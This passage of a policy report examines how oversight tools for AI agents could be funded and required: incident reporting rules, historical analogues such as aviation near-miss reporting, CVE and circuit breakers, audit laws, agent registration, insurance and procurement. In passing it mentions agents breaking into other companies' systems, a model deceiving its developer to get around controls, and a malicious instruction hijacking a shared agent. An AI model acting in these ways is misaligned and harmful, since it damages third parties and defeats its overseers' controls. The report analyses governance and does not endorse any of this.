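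Attacking agents may carry no ID, so a more practical tool might be a register that lists the computer addresses from which each company runs its agents and a contact who can stop them at any hour. This would help with accidents at responsible companies, though not with criminals. It would also be fairly cheap, which suggests that companies may lack it mainly because few expected to need it.

It is less clear whom a developer must tell about such an event. SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen models or loss of control, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that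 deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke such deception. An agent that breaks into another company's systems but injures nobody could easily fall outside this definition, which New York has also adopted.

The EU's AI Act is broader in some ways, since its "serious incidents" include serious harm to property. Companies have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases. But the definition mainly covers harm that has already happened, so the companies best placed to give an early warning may have no duty to report an attack that the victim contains in time.

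Only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed can be studied, so they probably make detection look better than it is. Still, they are evidence against treating all missing governance tools as one problem. OpenClaw could have scanned skills sooner, and Meta already had access to the tools it needed, but neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could have built a common contact system alone.

### Which tools exist

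Any list of missing tools mixes three situations. Some tools have not been built, meaning there is no working version that separate companies can share. Others have been built but not adopted, such as separate identities for agents, which most companies don't assign. Others are not yet needed, because an existing system does the job or nobody has shown a harm that the tool would have prevented.

The last judgement is the least certain. A court for agents seems unnecessary while their owners can sue each other. But a tool for rare disasters will always look unnecessary beforehand, so the table lists an emergency circuit breaker that covers many companies as "not built". "Pilot" in the table includes products that are on sale or live but have few users.

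| Tool | Status in late 2026 | Evidence | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of a company's own agents | Wide use | Palo Alto Networks has contracts worth $170 million a year for Prisma AIRS, and 37% of organisations evaluated agents in live use in 2025 | Built; many companies have yet to adopt it |
| Separate channels for agents | Wide use | Claude alone made over 1.2 billion calls a month through MCP-compatible connections | Built, but closing a channel does not stop agents that use ordinary websites |
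| Public incident databases | Wide use | Sidhu and colleagues describe three, which depend on news and volunteers | Built, with patchy coverage |
| Separate credentials for agents inside a company | Pilot | Otsuka and colleagues rate one approach as ready, but only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities | Built but not adopted |
| Signed approval of purchases | Pilot | ChatGPT Wallet opened to some US subscribers in November 2026, and Mastercard calls agent payment volumes not yet significant | Built; adoption has just begun |
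| Agent IDs that other companies accept | Pilot | Otsuka and colleagues find incompatible formats; Ruan notes a blockchain registry that went live in January 2026 under a draft standard | Built but not adopted |
| Third-party testing with public information | Pilot | *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found such information for 7 of 30 agents | Built but not adopted |
| Threat-sharing between developers | Pilot | The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers six companies | Built, with few members |
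| Proof of who authorised a chain of agents | Proposed | Otsuka and colleagues find no deployed standard | Not built |
| Near-miss reporting across companies | Proposed | Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system | Not built at the scale of an industry |
| Pooled monitoring across companies | Proposed | Srikumar and Nguyen report that logs are spread among companies that do not share them | Not built |
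| Emergency circuit breaker across companies | Proposed | Microsoft's free toolkit can stop agents inside one company; Chan describes a version for many | Not built; the need is hard to judge in advance |
| Reversal of payments through several agents | Proposed | Card chargebacks are routine, but Visa says there is no settled method for chains of agents | Not built |
| Escrow that releases money on proof of delivery | Proposed | *TessPay* describes a design | Not yet needed for card purchases, which buyers can already dispute |
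| Courts and legislatures for agents | Proposed | Ruan found no court and one experimental voting system | Not yet needed while owners can use human institutions |

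## How did other industries pay for oversight systems that earned nothing?

Aviation, finance and software security once lacked much of what AI agents lack now, including near-miss reports, shared identifiers and emergency circuit breakers. Governments or compulsory fees paid for most of the systems that filled these gaps, and several came only after a disaster. Website encryption is the main exception, because private money was enough to spread it across most of the web. Several of the systems have been harder to maintain than to set up.

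### Near-miss reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. The FAA had started its own reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots distrusted it because the FAA could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports.

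A pilot who makes a mistake sends NASA a report. Analysts read it, call the pilot if they need more detail, remove the names and add the report to a public database. If the hazard is urgent, they also alert whoever can fix it. In return, the FAA waives the penalty for most unintentional violations that the pilot reports within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

Around 2000, the aviation reporting system cost roughly $2 million a year and received more than 30,000 reports annually, which works out to less than $70 per report. It now receives about 100,000 a year. Passengers benefit most, and they pay for much of it through taxes on tickets. The reports can't be used to measure how often a mistake happens, because people choose what to report. If more pilots complain about a runway, it may have become more dangerous, or pilots may just have started talking about it.

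### A catalogue of software flaws

Before 1999, two security products might use different names for the same software flaw, so a company using both could not easily tell whether it had one problem or two. That year, MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, set up Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) to give each flaw a single number. The US government has been CVE's only funder since then, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*.

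The government shares the cost of the catalogue with the organisations that assign CVE numbers. There are more than 460 of them, according to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025), which sponsors the programme. Many are software companies whose staff describe the flaws in their own products. CISA opposes handing the programme to industry, because a company that discloses a flaw helps its customers but may lose sales. This conflict of interest is real, although CISA was also defending its own role.

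The Department of Homeland Security traditionally funded the CVE vulnerability database one year at a time, according to Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). In April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract to run CVE would expire on the 16th. CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025) put the contract at $57.8 million, but some of that money may have paid for other work, because MITRE referred to "Programs" in the plural. CVE's annual budget is not public.

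Others began preparing for CVE to fail. According to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), some people involved in CVE created a foundation to explore running it without depending on one government. The EU's cybersecurity agency launched its own system of identifiers, and the security firm VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers. These precautions were sensible, but if the systems diverge, defenders will again have several names for the same flaw.

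CVE's funding now looks safer. CSO Online's sources said it had moved from competing for leftover money to a protected line in CISA's budget. The minutes of the CVE Board (2026) record an assurance that there would be no funding cliff in March. But when a board member asked again to see MITRE's contract, MITRE's staff said they could not provide it, so outsiders can't tell how long the money will last or what MITRE has to deliver for it.

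A law could make the programme more stable. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal to do this through the 2027 defence bill. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The concerns about stability and rigidity are both reasonable, because a law that protects the programme in detail may also make it hard to change when the number of flaws doubles.

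### What one lapse can do

At a related service, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the contract for analysts did lapse in February 2024, and their work almost stopped. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the NVD, which adds details to each CVE record, such as how severe the flaw is and which products have it. Companies use these details to decide what to fix first. NIST signed a new contract in May and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September.

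NIST had no realistic way to keep that promise, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). About 13,000 flaws were in the backlog at the start of June, and new ones kept arriving. To catch up, NIST had to process about 6,200 a month, but it has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The new team was not fully trained until November. By the end of 2025, the backlog had passed 27,000.

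The inspector general blames the backlog on NIST's lack of a strategic plan for the database. NIST also spent months upgrading its system to show who had done each analysis before it would use similar data from CISA. NIST (2026) emphasises the workload. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and its analysts processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. These explanations are compatible. The lapse started the backlog, and by the time NIST had a trained team again, the work was growing faster than the team could handle. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw and began concentrating on the most important ones.

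Researchers now use AI to find flaws, which adds to the CVE program's workload. IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) reports that organisations had published more than 67,000 CVE records by mid-September, with 96,000 forecast for the year. AI also produces convincing reports of flaws that may not matter, and someone has to check those too. CISA has published a framework for improving the records, but it sets no deadlines.

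### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts connections, and much of the web relied on it in 2014. That April, researchers disclosed a flaw in it called Heartbleed. OpenSSL let a visitor's computer send a message and ask the server to repeat it, to check that the connection was still open. An attacker could send one word and claim that it was 64 kilobytes long. The server would then send back the word and whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords or the server's secret keys.

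The faulty OpenSSL code had been in use for about two years. Hardly anyone had the job of inspecting it, although it was public. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's money, wrote after the disclosure that OpenSSL usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. It also earned money from consulting and support contracts, though never as much as $1 million a year. Only one person worked on it full time. Marquess argued that it needed at least six people who could maintain the software without having to seek commercial work.

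This was free riding on a large scale, since the companies that used OpenSSL could easily have afforded six salaries. Consulting did not solve the problem, because customers pay for the features they want and have little reason to pay for a review of old code that everyone uses.

Seventeen days after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a security flaw in OpenSSL, the Linux Foundation announced a fund in response. About a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, for a total of about $3.9 million. The fund soon paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

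Heartbleed showed that large companies will pay for a shared tool without a law requiring it, at least when a failure has frightened all of them at once and the cost is small. But the money went mainly to projects that people already knew were important. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool that volunteers maintained and companies had built into a vast number of products. Many companies again discovered how much they depended on software they had barely supported.

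### Where private money was enough

HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, is the best counter-example. A website that uses it needs a certificate, a file showing that the visitor has reached the right address. Website owners once had to buy certificates, install them by hand and remember to renew them, so many owners of small sites went without HTTPS.

Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public in December 2015, issues and renews certificates automatically and for free. A non-profit runs it with money from sponsors and donors. Its first backers included Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Cisco, which sells network equipment. The founders started work before Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance, although the disclosures probably made encryption easier to promote.

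Automation kept Let's Encrypt's costs very low. In June 2017, it served about 46 million websites on a budget of $2.61 million a year. By February 2020, it served nearly 192 million on about $3.35 million, or less than two cents per website. Over the same period, the encrypted share of page loads worldwide rose from about 58% to 81%. NIST could not expand its database as cheaply, because it paid people to examine each flaw.

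Free certificates were only one reason encryption spread across the web. Chan notes that faster processors had made encryption less of a burden on computers. In 2014 Google announced that it would rank encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results, and in 2018 its Chrome browser began labelling unencrypted sites "Not secure". A shop that had ignored its visitors' privacy now had to worry that the label would scare them away. A few browser makers could therefore put pressure on millions of websites without any new law.

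The web also came to depend on Let's Encrypt because of its success. In 2020, Let's Encrypt found that a bug had let it issue about three million certificates without repeating a required check. Industry rules gave it a few days to cancel them. It cancelled more than half in time and left the rest valid for a while to avoid breaking websites that had not yet replaced theirs.

HTTPS fits the theory that companies build tools for their own customers, because it protects a website's visitors and browser makers compete for those same people. However, a certificate does not show that a site is honest, and criminals can get one for a fraudulent shop. Companies' own efforts were enough to give visitors a private connection to the right address, but left much of the work of dealing with fraud to others.

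### Compulsory fees in finance

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, it consisted of thousands of legal entities. Regulators and other banks struggled to work out which of them owed money to whom, partly because different databases recorded the same company under different names and codes. Governments responded with the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for any organisation that takes part in financial transactions.

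An organisation buys its Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) from an approved issuer, usually for less than $100 a year. The issuer checks the organisation's details and passes part of the fee to the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which regulators set up in 2014 to oversee the system. The organisations that need to be identified therefore pay for a system that anyone can search for free, and its income grows with the number of identifiers.

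Organisations pay for legal entity identifiers (LEIs) largely because rules require them to. From January 2018, an EU rule obliged investment firms to obtain an LEI from each corporate client before trading for it. The number of LEIs roughly doubled during 2017. In a 2019 review, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, found that few organisations got an LEI unless a rule required it. Many holders also let their LEI lapse when they no longer need it to trade, so their details in the register may go out of date.

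US stock markets have both a cheaper safeguard and a much more expensive one. The cheaper one is the circuit breaker, which halts trading after large falls. Exchanges introduced circuit breakers a year after 19 October 1987, when share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day. Chan notes that the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), standardised them. A common rule keeps any one exchange from profiting by staying open, and it costs little beyond the trading that exchanges lose during a halt.

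Even a tool this simple needed maintenance. The first trigger was a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, about 12% at the time. The exchanges later raised it to 350 points, but share prices rose much faster. By 27 October 1997, a 350-point fall was less than 5%. The circuit breakers closed the market early that day, which many people thought was unjustified. The exchanges then changed the triggers to percentages.

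In the flash crash of May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation because they had to combine records from many separate markets. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of every order and trade in US shares and options. Of the cases in this section, it is the closest to pooled monitoring of AI agents.

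The project's first contractor missed the 2017 deadline and lost the job, and brokers did not begin reporting until June 2020. In 2016, the SEC expected running the central database to cost at most about $55 million a year. By 2024, the annual budget was more than $200 million, partly because there was far more trading data than expected. Critics object to the government collecting records of millions of people's investments.

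The exchanges and brokers have fought over who should pay for the system. In 2023, the SEC approved a formula that split the system's cost for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. But the exchanges could pass their share on, so the brokers might end up paying everything. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck the formula down, leaving the SEC with no settled way to fund the system more than a decade after ordering it.

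### Disasters, compulsion and upkeep

| System | What prompted it | Who benefits | Who pays | Cost | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | A 1974 crash that repeated another airline's near miss | Passengers and crews | The FAA | About $2 million a year around 2000 | Reports cannot measure how often mistakes happen |
| CVE | Different names for the same flaw | Everyone who uses or defends software | The US government, with records from companies | Annual budget not public | Funding nearly lapsed in 2025 |
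| OpenSSL | Heartbleed, for the later funding | Most people who use the web | Consulting clients, then technology companies | $3.9 million pledged over three years from 2014 | Too few people maintained it before 2014 |
| Let's Encrypt | Costly and awkward certificates | Websites and their visitors | Sponsors and donors | $3.35 million a year in 2020 | One bug affected three million certificates |
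| LEI | The collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 | Regulators and trading partners | Organisations that register | Usually under $100 a year each | Low take-up where no rule requires it |
| Circuit breakers | The 1987 crash | Investors | Exchanges, through lost trading | Small | Triggers out of date by 1997 |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | The 2010 flash crash | Regulators and investors | Exchanges and brokers | Over $200 million a year in 2024 | Delays, rising costs and a lawsuit over fees |

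Five of these seven systems got their funding or rules after a disaster. This suggests that disasters help such systems get built, but the sample is biased because a list of well-known systems leaves out the disasters after which nobody built anything. CVE and Let's Encrypt also show that a disaster isn't necessary. Both solved a problem that already annoyed the people who dealt with it every day.

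Some industries responded to disasters much faster than others. Companies promised money for OpenSSL within 17 days, circuit breakers took a year, and aviation reporting took 16 months. Brokers didn't begin reporting to the Consolidated Audit Trail until ten years after the flash crash. The quick responses cost little and needed agreement from a few organisations. The audit trail needed thousands of firms to change their records, and each had a reason to dispute its share of the bill. Work on a large shared system may have to start well before a disaster creates support for it.

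Compulsory funding was most useful where much of the benefit went to outsiders, or where one firm could gain by staying out. It also weakened control over costs. The SEC decides what the audit trail must record, but the exchanges and brokers pay for it, so the SEC does not bear the cost of an extra requirement. Let's Encrypt's voluntary sponsors can leave if it wastes their money, but they can also leave if they lose interest, which is a risk for a service that most websites expect to be free.

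Maintenance was weakest where income did not grow with the workload. Each new Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) brings in a fee, but NIST gets no extra money when it has another software flaw to analyse. Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL gained users every year but almost no extra money. Public funding can keep up if someone raises the budget as the work grows, and automation can reduce the need for increases, but neither helps if the contract lapses and the trained staff leave.

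### How far agents resemble aircraft, companies and software

Aviation's arrangement depends on the FAA's power to suspend a pilot's licence, which makes a waiver valuable to the pilot. Most people who run agents have no licence to lose, so a regulator has less to offer them in return for a report. It could waive fines or keep reports out of lawsuits, but this works only if the operator faces fines or lawsuits. Pilots also have a personal reason to prevent crashes, while the operator of an agent that damages someone else's system may not suffer.

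The LEI model is hard to apply to individual agents because they are so easy to copy. If a business starts 10,000 short-lived agents in a day and each needs a $60 identifier, it owes $600,000. A registry could instead charge the business once and let it issue IDs to its own agents. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF among the organisations building ways to verify agents and their authority.

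Someone would still have to refuse agents without an ID. Investment firms can enforce the LEI because companies need those firms in order to trade. Card networks could similarly require an ID from agents that buy things, and cloud companies could require one from customers who rent computers. Neither could easily enforce this on an agent that runs on its owner's laptop with a freely downloadable model, as some OpenClaw agents can.

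An emergency halt has the same problem. A stock exchange can halt trading by ceasing to match buyers with sellers, but agents don't all operate through one exchange. An AI company could suspend access to its model, but that would stop every agent that depends on it, including those doing useful work in hospitals or warehouses, and copies of open models would keep running. An emergency halt is more practical within one service, such as a payment network, than for agents in general.

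Ordinary software is the closest comparison to AI agents, because both are easy to copy, cross borders and usually need no licensed operator. CVE, the catalogue of software vulnerabilities, works under these conditions, and hundreds of organisations contribute records voluntarily. A similar catalogue of agent failures could help everyone who runs the same agent, but it would be harder to organise. A CVE number usually refers to a flaw in a product that somebody can repair, while an agent may fail because of how one company's model handles another company's tool and a third company's instructions. Each company could reasonably say that its own part worked as designed.

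Countries that share a global catalogue also have to settle which government pays for it. Some Europeans are uneasy about relying on a service that the US government funds, according to CSO Online, and there have reportedly been talks about making an EU law refer to the EU's own identifiers instead. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes a successor to CVE funded by several governments, philanthropy and industry. One missed contract would then be less likely to stop the service, but each funder could wait for the others to pay.

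## Can law, insurance and procurement create paying customers?

A law can make companies buy governance tools that they would otherwise refuse. But so far the new American audit law covers only the largest developers of AI models, and most companies that run agents have no similar duty. Liability, insurance and government contracts reach more of these companies, but they work badly when nobody can trace an agent or estimate the damage it might do.

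If a shared tool costs ten firms 1 unit each per year and each gains only 0.5 from it, they will not buy it, however much it helps outsiders. If the law fines each firm 2 for going without the tool, each will pay its share. The law creates the demand, the firms pay (and probably pass on some of the cost), and suppliers compete for the work. A lawsuit, a higher insurance premium or a lost government contract can have the same effect as the fine.

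### Liability

Without liability, a firm skips a check on its agent's work that costs 6 if it would bear only 4 of the 10 in losses that the check prevents. If victims could always recover the other 6 from the firm, it would gain by paying for the check. In practice, some victims never learn who harmed them, and others can't afford to sue. If victims recover a share p of their losses, the firm buys the check when

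4 + 6p > 6

which means that p has to be more than one third.

Some governance tools affect how likely a company is to be held liable for harm. An agent ID or a complete log helps a victim prove a case, so a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to avoid these tools, even though it has a reason to buy tools that prevent harm. Liability alone is therefore a poor way to fund identification and logging. The law would have to require these tools directly, or let courts infer that a company's missing records would have hurt its case.

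Liability also tends to fall on the company that uses an AI system. Customers sue the company whose name is on the product, according to Fathom's *The Missing Layer*, which draws on interviews with people in healthcare, property and other industries. Fathom sponsored a California law on private AI verifiers, so it has an interest in showing demand for them. One interviewee, the property investor Dave Garland, complains that older industries have to take on all the liability for systems they neither control nor fully audit. These companies have good reason to demand evidence from their suppliers, but a small company has little bargaining power with a large AI developer.

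A small company may also be unable to pay for the damage. If it has $1 million in assets, it loses no more from a $100 million accident than from a $1 million one, so it has little reason to spend money on preventing the larger one.

### What the new laws require

Most AI laws require developers to describe how they manage risks, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way, after California and New York, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its law, SB 315, went further in July 2026 by also requiring an outsider to check. The bill passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0.

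The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 2028, the company must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a redacted copy.

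The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack that an agent carries out without meaningful human oversight counts if it could do that much harm. The framework must also cover models that the developer uses internally. The audit can cover dangerous agents, but only as part of a large developer's plans for extreme events. A shop whose purchasing agent cheats its suppliers has no duty under the Act, and neither does a small startup that builds agents on another company's model.

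With so few customers, the audit market will be small. If eight developers each paid $2 million a year (both numbers are invented), auditors would earn $16 million, less than a tenth of what Palo Alto Networks' customers pay for Prisma AIRS. But the law's influence extends beyond Illinois. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states' laws amount to a national standard because the large developers offer their models nationwide.

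The penalties are low. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Victims can't sue under the Act (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Large developers may comply anyway to protect their reputations. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* analysis, 2026).

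California took a different approach with two laws signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up a process by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law covers AI systems in operation as well as models, so these organisations could inspect deployed agents. But nobody has to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, who pay annual fees. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell the audits it covers, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

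A company might still pay for an audit under SB 813 because it could help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit against a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Stronger legal protection would have created more demand for audits, but it would also have encouraged companies to look for lenient auditors, to the detriment of the people harmed by their systems.

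Illinois has thus created customers for audits, while California has mainly created rules for auditors. California legislators had also tried to require audits. An earlier version of SB 53, the state's law on advanced models, would have required them annually, and several other bills lost similar requirements. In opposing an early version of AB 1405, business groups argued that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent". Fathom argues that auditors cannot build lasting businesses while demand is occasional and every customer wants something different. A requirement that starts 18 months after the law passes, as in Illinois, is a sensible solution because auditors can hire and train people knowing that customers will come.

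New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates less demand for outside inspectors. It covers large developers and relies on disclosure and incident reports. Latham & Watkins found that it has no equivalent of the Illinois audit.

Most agents count as AI systems under the EU's AI Act, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), but most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems intended for listed areas such as education, justice and employment, as well as safety components of regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants would usually be high-risk, but one that buys a laptop charger would not.

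A high-risk system must record events automatically, and a person must be able to oversee and interrupt it. The company that uses the system must assign this oversight to someone with the right training and authority, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. These rules create customers for logging and oversight tools, but fewer for outside inspectors, because in most of the listed areas the provider may assess its own compliance. The postponed duties start in December 2027 for the listed areas and in August 2028 for products.

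These rules don't suit agents well even where they apply. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight a poor fit for systems meant to work largely without people. The rules also divide responsibility among the model's developer, the company that builds the agent and the company that uses it, and each may lack information that the others have.

| Law | Who has duties | Does it reach deployed agents? | What it makes companies buy |
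|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and users of high-risk AI | Yes, in high-risk uses, from December 2027 | Logging and human oversight |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large model developers | Only through the developer's management of catastrophic risks | An annual outside audit from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | A state agency and the verifiers it designates | Yes, if a company volunteers | Nothing |
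| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Only through the audits it covers | Registration, which auditors pay for |
| New York RAISE Act | Large model developers | Mostly indirectly | Internal work on disclosure and reporting |

### Registration for agents that harm strangers

None of the American laws in the table would help a victim find out who was running an agent. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose that agents act through "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, which are legal entities that can own property, sign contracts and be sued. AI systems would run each A-corp, but identifiable people would have to own it. A public registry would list each A-corp with its cryptographic keys, so a shop could check in a fraction of a second whether an agent belongs to an A-corp and how much it may spend. One A-corp could cover thousands of short-lived agents, which would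 avoid the cost of registering every copy.

Some businesses would use such a registry voluntarily. A supplier that delivers goods before receiving payment wants to know whom it can sue. But Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why voluntary registration would not be enough:

- The victim of an accident, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle, never had a chance to turn away an unregistered agent.
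- An agent may present false credentials.
- Some people who deal with agents want secrecy, for example to launder money.
- Others would rather not ask, because checking costs money and may drive away business.

Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents that take economically significant actions to be registered and show their credentials, and to require businesses to check them. A business that failed to check could share liability for harm the agent caused. The agent's owner could stay anonymous to the business, as a cardholder can, but an investigator with legal grounds could ask for the name. A narrower version would apply only to areas such as finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and driving.

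The proposal works well for the charger purchase, where the shop can refuse to sell. Accidents involving strangers are harder to address, although they are the first reason given for the mandate, because a pedestrian can't check an agent's credentials before a collision. The law would protect pedestrians indirectly if an unregistered vehicle could not buy fuel, insurance or repairs. Vehicles would also need something like a number plate that a witness can read. The attack on Hugging Face is harder still to address, because a duty to check customers does not stop agents that break in. A duty on cloud companies to check who rents their computers might help trace some attackers.

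A victim who finds the A-corp may still not get paid. Its owners would normally lose only what they had invested in it. If an A-corp with $2,000 causes $30,000 of damage, the victim may have to persuade a court to make the owners pay the rest. Arbel and colleagues expect courts to do this when an A-corp has too little money for its activities. But such a case could easily cost more than the missing $28,000, so many victims would give up. Compulsory insurance, which most places already have for drivers, would be more reliable.

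More speculatively, Arbel and colleagues argue that fining an A-corp would influence the agents that run it, because agents need money and computing power to achieve any goal. They also expect an A-corp that hands control to agents with conflicting goals to waste its assets and fail, leaving A-corps that each behave like a single, consistent actor. This depends on future agents planning carefully to protect a shared budget, and the paper has no experiment that tests it. But governments could adopt the registry and the rule of human ownership even if this prediction were wrong.

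### Insurance

An insurer can create a customer for a safety tool by charging less to firms that use it. If monitoring cuts a firm's expected claims from $50,000 to $30,000 a year, the insurer can reduce the premium by up to $20,000, so the firm can save money by buying a monitoring tool for $10,000. If the policy covers harm to other people, the tool the firm buys mainly protects them.

Insurers can also solve some free-riding problems. If a shared monitoring system costs 10 and saves each of ten firms 3 in insured losses, no firm will buy it alone. An insurer that covers four of those firms could buy it, because it would save 12 in claims. American car insurers fund a crash-testing institute for much the same reason.

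To price cover for agents, insurers need to know how often agents cause losses and which controls reduce them. Fathom argues that insurers lack the loss history, shared standards and independent assessments to price AI risk, so cover is unavailable or very expensive. Some specialised cover does exist, though. In 2025, Armilla began selling insurance for chatbot errors, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policy could pay out if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. An insurer can measure that risk in advance, but it is much narrower than the full range of harm an agent might cause to third parties.

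General insurers have been retreating from covering AI risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion could push companies towards specialised policies that require better controls. It could also leave them uninsured, in which case the people they harm may get no compensation.

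An insurer cannot set a price from only a few claims. If 1,000 insured firms make five claims in a year, the true rate could easily be between 2 and 12 per 1,000 firms. Results from one workplace may also be a poor guide to another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a test in which Anthropic's Claude model ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An insurer that had relied on the results from Anthropic's offices would have charged the *Journal* far too little.

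Insurers also have to worry about many firms making claims at once. Suppose an insurer charges 1,000 firms $1,500 each per year and ordinarily receives five claims averaging $200,000. It collects $1.5 million and pays out $1 million, so it makes a profit in an ordinary year. But if 300 of the firms use the same agent and one malicious instruction hijacks it at all of them, claims reach $60 million, which is forty years of premiums. Insurers usually limit or exclude cover for such risks, so the market may be weakest for the failures that systemic-risk tools are meant to prevent.

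New laws will only slightly ease the shortage of data. Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it exempts the reports from public-records requests. The state will publish anonymised yearly totals, starting by January 2029. Keeping the reports confidential may encourage companies to be frank, but an insurer that needs to know which control failed will learn little from the totals. A confidential system that gave insurers more detail would be more useful.

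Certification could supply some of the missing evidence. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, combines a standard for agents called AIUC-1 with audits and insurance. This is promising because a certifier with a stake in the insurance loses money if it approves bad agents, though the incentive extends only to losses the policy covers. Garland told Fathom that without such a stake, a badge bought from a firm that approved a limited demonstration is marketing.

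### Government purchasing

A government can require safeguards from its suppliers without regulating everyone else. Cloud companies that sell to US federal agencies, for example, have long had to get security approval through a programme called FedRAMP, and have usually paid an accredited assessor to examine their systems. The assessors have customers because the government will not buy without the approval.

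Federal rules on buying and using AI already apply to some agents. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and make sure people can intervene. An agent that helps decide who receives benefits could fall under these rules. A supplier that wants the contract has a reason to build in logs and a stop function, and it may offer them to its other customers. But agencies can waive some requirements, and the rules don't cover a private company's agents.

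Suppliers are more likely to accept such terms when the contract is large. If an outside assessment costs $400,000, a company that expects $1 million in profit from government sales will pay for it, but one that expects $200,000 will stay out unless the assessment also wins it private customers. Governments could attract more suppliers by accepting one another's assessments.

Procurement creates demand most effectively for tools that protect the buyer and the people it serves. A tax office will insist on knowing what its own agent did, but it gains little from paying for a system that traces other people's agents. It could require its suppliers to join a shared system for reporting incidents, but it would then be paying, through the contract price, for a benefit to everyone else.

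### When the inspected company pays the inspector

Under nearly all these arrangements, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract. An auditor with only eight large developers as customers could lose an eighth of its income or more if one of them left.

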